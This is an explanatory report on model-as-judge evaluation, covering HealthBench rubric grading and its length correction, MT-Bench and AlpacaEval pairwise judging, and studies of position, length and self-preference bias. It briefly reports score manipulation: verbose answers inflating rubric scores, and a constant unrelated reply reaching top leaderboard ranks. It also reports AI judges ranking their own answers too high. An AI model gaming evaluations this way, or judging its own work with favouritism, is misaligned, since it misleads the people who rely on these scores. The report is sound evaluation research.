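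In their analysis, differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where neither problem was present. Writing clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, although these categories explain only about 3% of its variation. Clarifying the criteria may help less, since *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), which uses HealthBench among other data, found that clearer rubrics made model judges agree more with one another but not with humans.

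The 34 consensus criteria are also a tiny part of the benchmark. Most of the other criteria belong to a single conversation, and OpenAI's check provides little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies them. For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians applied the full rubrics to one answer per conversation. They agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, so even a physician's score is a rough measure of a single answer.

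OpenAI's check did not cover the points assigned to each criterion, because the physicians only decided whether an answer met a criterion. It also does not show whether the criteria include everything important, or whether a model with a higher score leads to better care. As evidence on care, Ravichandran and colleagues cite a deployment with the healthcare provider Penda Health, in which clinicians who used a language model tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. One deployment cannot show whether errors fall further as HealthBench scores rise.

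### The same answers under other judges

Inspect Evals reran parts of HealthBench with a cheaper judge, GPT-4o mini. The table compares its scores with those OpenAI published.

| Model | HealthBench: published | HealthBench: GPT-4o mini | Hard: published | Hard: GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

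With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the gap between the first and last models on the full benchmark shrank from 17 points to 8. A less accurate judge would have this effect, as the arithmetic for Omni-MATH showed, but it is not the only possible cause. Inspect Evals also generated new answers, used 250 conversations for each run, and had to use a later version of Gemini. On HealthBench Hard, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed places, though the new gap between them is well within the margin of error.

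Before choosing GPT-4o mini, Inspect Evals compared it with two newer models on the physicians' verdicts and found no statistically significant difference. Such a result may not be reassuring, as *MeditronFO* shows. Its judge, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, had almost the same macro F1 (0.698) as GPT-4.1. Yet it scored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 6.4 points below OpenAI's own figure on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only the consensus criteria, and it was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria for single conversations. The answers were again new, so the judge may not account for the whole gap. *MeditronFO* compares models only under the same judge, not with published scores.

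### The deduction for long answers

About 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness, and only 8% concern the quality of communication. A long answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, even if a patient or clinician would prefer a shorter one. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI acknowledges that developers could use long answers to raise scores artificially, and introduces a correction:

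adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000)

On a scale from 0 to 100, the deduction on HealthBench is 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, not counting the model's hidden reasoning. The deduction is 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark for clinicians. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rates. OpenAI estimated these rates by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity.

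The correction reorders OpenAI's own models on HealthBench:

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 falls from first place to last. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) shows an even larger effect for a medical model. Before the correction, KMed-31B scored 41.9 on HealthBench Hard and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6. After the correction, KMed-31B scored 25.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.2, because KMed-31B's answers were much longer, averaging about 4,100 characters compared with about 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

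The correction deducts the same amount for a useful warning as for padding of the same length. Its rates come from OpenAI's models and may not suit answers by other models or by people. The correction also makes older scores hard to compare with new ones. OpenAI reported a score of 67.2 for GPT-5 in an earlier chart, before updating its implementation of the benchmark. The model now scores 63.1 without the length correction and 57.7 with it.

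### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional, released by OpenAI in April 2026, covers three kinds of work that clinicians might give a chatbot: consultations about patients, writing and documentation, and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their natural frequency. The rubrics are much shorter than in the original benchmark. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 11.45 criteria per question in its HealthBench sample and 2.16 in its HealthBench Professional sample.

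For a human baseline, physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and access to the internet. These scored 43.7. The scores at launch were:

| Source of answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Newer models score higher. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the software company Vellum listed length-adjusted scores of 63.4 for Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results later that month because it had misconfigured the tests, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The 63.4 may therefore be out of date.

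Anyone who reruns the benchmark also has to apply the length correction at the right stage. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical benchmarks, applies it to each of a model's 4,200 grades, then averages the corrected grades and clips only the mean.

### Models that outscore physicians

Physicians did far worse on the original HealthBench. Their unaided answers scored 0.13, according to Inspect Evals' summary of OpenAI's results. Physicians who could see answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models scored 0.31. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that their edits improved on those answers. With answers from the April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3, physicians scored 0.48, and the models alone scored 0.49.

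GPT-4.1 was also the judge, so it graded its own answers and those of another OpenAI model against the physicians'. Judges may favour answers like their own, and a physician's answer may not look much like GPT-4.1's. The scoring also favours chatbots regardless of the judge, because a physician who gives only the one piece of advice that matters can miss most of the available points, and OpenAI had not yet introduced its length correction. The selection of examples for HealthBench Professional, however, puts models at a disadvantage, since physicians chose many of them to make models fail.

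A comparison with human graders gives better evidence on favouritism. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of physicians wrote answers without AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with models' answers. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above the physicians' on accuracy, completeness, communication and other qualities. A model judge's preference for its own family cannot explain that result. However, OpenAI designed and reported the study, and the written replies to representative conversations that it tested are only part of physicians' work.

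### Errors that no criterion covers

Rubrics are attractive mainly because they break a vague judgement into small decisions that other people can inspect. If a score looks wrong, a physician can find the criterion responsible and check the judge's verdict, or argue that the criterion deserves fewer points. Specific criteria also make the judge's own medical knowledge less important, much as a reference answer does. Farrow and colleagues showed this by having three judges of different strength score pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions. With a generic rubric, the judges differed widely in how often they scored the correct answer higher. They differed less when the rubric listed the facts to check.

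But a specific criterion helps catch an error only if its writer anticipated it. To measure how often rubrics miss errors, Farrow and colleagues took answers by o3 and had another model, which could not see the rubric, insert one medical error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

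On both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, the most common result was a tie between the original and the altered answer. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results as the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The share was 0.599 on HealthBench and close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional. In one example, an answer that recommended a hundred times the safe dose scored about the same as the safe answer. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers largely agreed that such errors could change a patient's care.

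A better judge would probably not solve this. Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 HealthBench pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, and ties were still the most common result. Planted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally, and nobody had verified that the original answers were free of errors. Even so, a high score on these rubrics is weak evidence that an answer contains no dangerous mistake. This also affects training, because developers now use rubric scores as rewards, and an error that no criterion mentions doesn't lower the reward.

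Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added a criterion for each known type of error. This caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but the judge frequently flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. The second split each answer into separate claims and checked them against search results. This flagged the planted error in about 78% of 380 pairs with tied scores. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, but without an independent check it is unclear how many of those claims were wrong.

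## MT-Bench and AlpacaEval: a model picks the better of two answers

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, both from 2023, are the best-known benchmarks that use pairwise comparison. The judge usually gets only a general instruction to pick the better of two answers, whereas HealthBench gives its judge a list of criteria for each conversation. Most of the prompts have no reference answer, so researchers check these judges by comparing their choices with people's.

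### How MT-Bench works

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The benchmark has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and the humanities. In one question, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

To compare two models, the judge (originally GPT-4) reads both conversations. Its instructions are to consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. The judge writes a short explanation and then chooses A, B or a tie. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. An answer won only if the judge preferred it both times, and any other result counted as a tie.

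When judging answers to mathematics problems with the standard prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems that it solved correctly when asked separately. It failed in only 3 of 20 when it first wrote its own solution and used that as a reference. However, Krumdick and colleagues later found that some of the references GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench were wrong.

Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 score single answers from 1 to 10. A model's MT-Bench score is the average over all 160 turns. Scoring single answers takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair of models, but the main evidence Zheng and colleagues give for trusting the judge comes from pairwise comparisons.

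### What the 85% agreement covers

For that evidence, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, while they agreed with one another 81% of the time. Both figures are for the first turn and leave out ties, including comparisons in which GPT-4 changed its verdict after the swap. The table gives the results with and without ties, and the number of votes in brackets.

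| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| First turn, without ties | 85% (859) | 81% (479) |
| First turn, with ties | 66% (1,343) | 63% (721) |
| Second turn, without ties | 85% (864) | 82% (474) |
| Second turn, with ties | 66% (1,325) | 67% (707) |

The 85% figure therefore covers only 64% of the first-turn votes. Across all first-turn votes, GPT-4 and a person agreed about two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third for random choice among three verdicts.

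As with HealthBench, matching a typical person is a modest standard. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate the highest score a judge could reach by always voting with the majority. On the first turn, that maximum is 90% when ties are excluded, and GPT-4 came close with 85%. When ties are included, the maximum is 81%, and GPT-4 scored only 66%.

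The agreement figure also depends on which models are compared. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant, to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy. Excluding ties, agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Developers usually want to compare closely matched models, for which 70% agreement is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

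When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better. People may also be persuaded by a fluent explanation whether or not it is right, and the study cannot separate these two effects.

### Twenty-one newer judges

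*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgements. It used three sets of comparisons: 2,391 from MT-Bench with human preferences, 350 pairs from JudgeBench in which one answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench of a chosen and a rejected answer. The table shows six of the judges. Repeatability measures how closely a judge's verdicts match when it sees the same comparison again, with 1 as perfect agreement.

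| Judge | MT-Bench: raw agreement | MT-Bench: kappa | JudgeBench: kappa | MT-Bench: repeatability | MT-Bench: position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.932 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
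| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below raw agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one-third. But correcting 85% raw agreement for that much chance agreement gives (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, while the measured kappas are around 0.5. Ties probably explain much of the remaining gap, because the raw figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement is one-third, a kappa of 0.5 corresponds to raw agreement of 67%, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% with ties included in 2023. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about whether either answer is better.

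MT-Bench also hardly separates the judges. All 21 kappas lie within 13.5 points of each other, so a small difference can move a judge several places in the ranking. On JudgeBench, the kappas range from 0.271 to 0.875. When *JudgeBench* (2024) introduced the test, a judge based on GPT-4o scored only 57%, but Claude Opus 4.6 now picks the correct answer about 96% of the time.

Judges' ranks varied greatly between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. That is a fall of 15 places in the paper's table of ranks, although the abstract gives the largest move as 14. The narrow spread of MT-Bench scores cannot explain a fall this large. Llama matched people's preferences about as well as much stronger models did, but it was poor at telling which of two answers was correct. Good agreement on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a judge can grade difficult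 factual or mathematical work.

Norman and colleagues turned off or limited reasoning for most of the models that can reason before answering, so the results may understate how well those models can judge.

### How a judge can be consistent and biased

A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time a comparison is repeated, so repeating the test cannot reveal the fault. Swapping the two answers can, because the judge then picks the other one. If the better answer comes first in half the comparisons, this judge is right half the time, which is no better than chance.

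In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers to a user's question about business etiquette in Japan and preferred whichever came first. It justified each verdict by calling the winner more detailed, so a plausible explanation doesn't rule out position bias.

In the 2026 tests, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most repeatable judges on MT-Bench but also had the strongest position bias. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the answer shown first, with each pair shown in both orders. By that definition, Qwen's 0.192 would mean it chose one position about 69% of the time. But the size of the bias is uncertain, because a bias that large would normally require at least 38% of verdicts to change with the order, and the paper reports 19%.

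Position matters most when the answers are close in quality. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in either order for 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but for only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude v1. Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% for mathematics and coding to 36% for the humanities. The instruction to ignore order made little difference. On a set of very similar answers, GPT-4 was consistent in 65% of cases with the full prompt and 62.5% with a shorter prompt that omitted the instruction.

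In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges and called the bias negligible in current models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, did much worse in the larger study. Soumik's test was too easy because it used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. Judges in 2023 already returned a tie for identical answers, but they often changed their verdicts when the answers were only similar.

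*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, in which four judges compared pairs of summaries of 200 Guardian science articles and had to choose a winner. If a judge chose at random, swapping the order of the two summaries would reverse its choice in 50% of pairs. Swapping them reversed the best judge's choice in 24% of pairs and that of the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, in up to 53%.

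The favoured position depended on the layout of the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second summary when the article came after the summaries, and strongly favoured the first when the article came before them. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A correction measured under one layout may therefore increase the bias under another.

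Running each comparison in both orders removes the advantage of position but produces more ties. AlpacaEval randomises the order instead, which stops one model from always having the better position but doesn't correct individual errors. Zarei and colleagues let the judge call two summaries equal and made it assess them criterion by criterion, which together cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. They did not check the verdicts against human preferences, so the more consistent judges may not have been more accurate. When Zheng and colleagues added worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, its consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

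### Do judges still prefer longer answers?

Early judges showed an obvious length bias. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of each item, which made the answers longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 9%.

In the 2026 tests, the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was practically zero (below 0.011) for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias has become much less of a practical concern, but warn that they used only one prompt and one way of measuring it. Other recent studies still find a strong preference for longer answers, in some cases with the same judges.

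Soumik tested five of the 21 on 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, the last two scores are hard to distinguish from zero.

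In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built answers from a fixed number of true and false statements, then added authoritative-sounding clauses that carried no information. On pairs with equal content, GPT-4o mini chose the elaborated answer every time. Obvious filler had the opposite effect, so the bias seems to be towards apparent substance rather than length. Across fifteen judges, the bias was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones.

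The methods measure different things. Ordinary answers differ in both length and quality, and a simple correlation cannot separate the two effects, so it may be near zero even if a judge favours the longer of two equally good answers. The controlled pairs hold the content fixed, but they are artificial. The study of Guardian summaries falls in between. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons at first, and 57% after Zarei and colleagues had every summary rewritten to about a tenth of its article's length. The original longer summaries may have contained more useful information, so part of the 74% may be deserved.

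Formatting can matter more than length. Four of the five judge models in Soumik's study strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average.

### AlpacaEval and its correction for length

AlpacaEval compares every model with the same baseline, which is GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 version. The tested model and the baseline each answer the same 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

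The original AlpacaEval did not correct for length because its designers had found that people also prefer longer answers. Without a correction, its scores were easy to manipulate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

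Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. It starts with a regression that predicts the judge's preference:

P(model wins) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

The function logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The first term is the difference in general quality between model m and baseline b. In the second term, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so making a long answer even longer has little further effect. The third term accounts for instruction x being harder for one model than the other.

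To obtain the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the second term to zero and average over the instructions:

win rate = 100 × average of logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

Suppose the quality term is −0.5, the instruction term is 0 and φ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is tanh(1), or about 0.76, which gives the model a 57% chance of winning. Without that term, the chance is 38%.

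The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. On the leaderboard, an older version of GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places, and several open models with long answers fell by eight or more. The correction also created a new way to manipulate the score, which an adjustment to the regression only partly fixed.

The regression gives each model one general quality level, adjusted only for the instruction. If a model writes longer answers when it has more information to include, those answers may also be its better ones. The regression can then remove some of that quality as if it were length bias.

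Xu and colleagues prove a stricter result for regressions in which each answer has its own quality, θ, and the judge adds a bonus, c, for a feature such as elaboration. If θ rises for every elaborated answer and c falls by the same amount, the predicted comparisons stay the same, so no number of comparisons can show how much of an answer's success comes from quality. AlpacaEval avoids this problem only by assuming that a model's quality is the same across instructions, apart from the adjustment for difficulty.

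An evaluator can settle the question by presenting the same content in a short and a long version, or by collecting a few trusted human labels to check whether the correction helps. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a correction of this kind improved results on LLMBar, where the attractive answer is deliberately the worse one, but made them worse on two other collections.

### Why a high correlation is weak validation

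Dubois and colleagues checked their correction against Chatbot Arena, where members of the public put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. For the 38 models on both leaderboards, the correction raised the rank correlation between them from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

Even with a correlation of 0.98, a typical model is about two places from its position on the other leaderboard. The correlation also doesn't show where in the ranking the differences are. If two rankings of 38 models were identical except that the top five appeared in reverse order, their correlation would be 0.996. The correlation depends mainly on separating weak models from strong ones, which is easy, while users mostly care about the order at the top.

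A high correlation also doesn't show what a benchmark measures. LiveBench, which uses answer keys and no judge, also correlates with Chatbot Arena, at 0.91 according to White and colleagues. Models that are better at mathematics and coding tend to be better at conversation too, so almost any sensible test will rank a wide range of models in a similar order.

Two leaderboards can also agree because they share a bias. Chatbot Arena's voters and AlpacaEval's judge may both reward an attractive style. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena only a "silver standard", noting that its users may focus on surface features over factual accuracy. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that using a model as judge was a better predictor of similar results between two benchmarks than measuring the same concept. The finding hardly changed when a different judge regraded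 some of the benchmarks.

*Benchmark^2* (2026) takes the opposite view and treats agreement with other benchmarks as a sign of quality. It averages a benchmark's rank correlations with others in the same field and classes an average above 0.7 as highly consistent. A very low average can reveal a broken benchmark, but this measure would also penalise a benchmark that tested something the others missed or lacked a bias they all shared.

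Validation against ordinary models is also weak evidence that a benchmark can resist deliberate manipulation. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that giving every question the same unrelated reply earned top-ranked scores on leaderboards of this kind, including length-controlled AlpacaEval.

### Do verdicts follow the stated criteria?

A judge's prompt usually lists the qualities the judge should consider. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether the judge's overall verdict reflects those qualities. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena in which a judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. For each comparison, the judge rated the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

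A regression then predicted the overall verdict from the five ratings. If the judge combined its ratings in a consistent way, the regression would explain most of the variation in the verdicts. The table shows how much of the variation was left unexplained, even when the regression allowed for curved relationships and interactions between criteria.

| Judge | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|
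| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges often fail to apply their own criteria. Their figures probably overstate this, because the judge's instructions were to decide how much each criterion mattered for each task. Correctness should count for more in a calculation than in a poem, but a single regression over all the prompts treats such legitimate differences as unexplained variation. The software also failed to extract between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek's ratings, depending on the set-up, and recorded failed verdicts as "no preference".

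Correlations between the ratings for most pairs of criteria were above 0.93, so a model that did well on style nearly always did well on completeness. Good models may be better at both, but the judges may also form a general impression and repeat it under each heading. In either case, the five ratings provide much less than five separate pieces of evidence. Conciseness was less correlated with the other criteria, but it had little influence on the overall verdict. The study covered only one benchmark, and its four judges are now old, so newer ones may do better.

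### What an Elo-style ranking hides

Leaderboards often turn many comparisons into one rating per model, using a method related to the Elo system in chess. The predicted chance that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Arena-Hard Auto converts its five possible verdicts into wins and losses, counting a strong preference three times as much as a weak one, and then finds the ratings that best fit the results. After these steps, the regression on the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the smooth ranking makes it hard to see how erratic the verdicts were.

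That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Ratings are averaged over hundreds of prompts, which should cancel random error and make them more regular than single verdicts. Each set-up had at most about a dozen models, and if the regression used one rating per model, five criteria could fit so few points closely by chance.

Ratings still lose information. Suppose model A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. The best-fitting ratings are equal, which wrongly implies that each model has a 50% chance of beating either of the others. Arena-Hard Auto cannot detect such a cycle because it compares each model only with the baseline. Its ranking assumes that if A does better than B against the baseline, A would also beat B directly.

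Cycles may be rare in practice. Zarei and colleagues looked for them in sets of three summaries where the judge's preferences stayed the same when the order of the summaries was swapped, and found them in at most 1.7% of those sets. But for some judges, most sets were excluded because of position bias, leaving as few as 117 of 800.

Error bars on the ratings don't account for bias in the judge either. Arena-Hard Auto calculates them by repeatedly resampling the judge's existing verdicts, so they show only how much the ratings might vary with a different sample of comparisons. If the judge consistently prefers longer answers, every resample contains the same preference, and the error bars can be narrow around a wrong rating.

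## Experiments on whether judges favour answers like their own

A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer medical questions and rank all the answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, and the other seven judges also placed those answers about second on average. Self-preference is the part of a judge's preference for its own answers that quality does not explain, so measuring it requires an outside standard of quality.

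### People as the standard

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used votes from Chatbot Arena as the standard. They looked at pairs in which one answer came from the judge itself, and compared how often the judge agreed with people when they preferred its answer and when they preferred the other one:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, when people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer, when people prefer that one)

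A judge that agrees with people equally often in both cases scores 0. GPT-4's verdicts were as follows.

| | People prefer GPT-4's answer | People prefer the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 picks its own answer | 1,852 | 160 |
| GPT-4 picks the other answer | 108 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other answer. The difference between these rates, 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520, is its bias score, the highest of the eight models tested. Three of the others had negative scores.

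The bias of 0.52 had only a small effect on GPT-4's win rate. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 90% of these comparisons, and people picked GPT-4's answer in 88%.

Mistakes in the human votes can also produce a high bias score. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, and people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time. Two such people would agree on 82% of comparisons, about the rate found for MT-Bench. People would then prefer GPT-4's answer in 820 cases, 10 of them wrongly, and the other answer in 180 cases, 90 of them wrongly. A judge that made no mistakes would agree with 810 of the 820 votes (99%) and 90 of the 180 (50%), so its bias score would be 0.49. GPT-4's score of 0.52 is therefore weak evidence of favouritism.

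### The same answer under different judges

Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. The measure is

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own judge

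If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and its own judge places it third, the bias is +2. The table shows five of the eight judges.

| Judge | Bias (positions) | Competing answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. The Qwen models usually ranked their own answers below most of the others, but still higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5's measured bias was low partly because the other judges already placed its answers about second, leaving it room to rank them only about one position higher.

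On average, the eight judges placed their own answers at position 3.4 in a list of eight. The correct positions must average 4.5, whatever the correct order, so the judges ranked their own answers about one position too high on average. The physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so any single judge might still be right about its own answers and the other seven wrong.

The measured bias depends on whether ranks or scores are compared. The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges scored them. A strict judge can give its own answers low scores and still score everyone else's lower, so Ansari and colleagues rely on ranks. Removing the scoring criteria left the bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 positions. The bias was smaller in a second test with 200 simulated consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions depending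 on the length of the conversation.

### Are more capable judges fairer?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models as judges on 100 prompts from AlpacaEval. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten, and answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equal. Each judge then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. The bias is the share of these pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs of other models' answers.

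LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its bias was +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three were close to neutral.

A model's skill at judging did not predict whether it was impartial about its own answers. Thirteen of the models could pick the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large. Of these, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly disfavoured them and three had little bias. The quality of a model's own answers had no clear relationship with its bias either.

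The directions of bias are less certain, because models also decided which answers were equal. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, about twice the gap that counted as equal. If these two models overrate a model's answers, that model will seem to disfavour itself when it judges its own answers correctly. Three human experts grouped some of the answers by quality, and their groupings matched the "equal" and "unequal" labels in 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. *Beyond the Surface (2025)* also uses models as its standard, and acknowledges that more capable models might give more accurate measurements.

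### Criteria that a program can check

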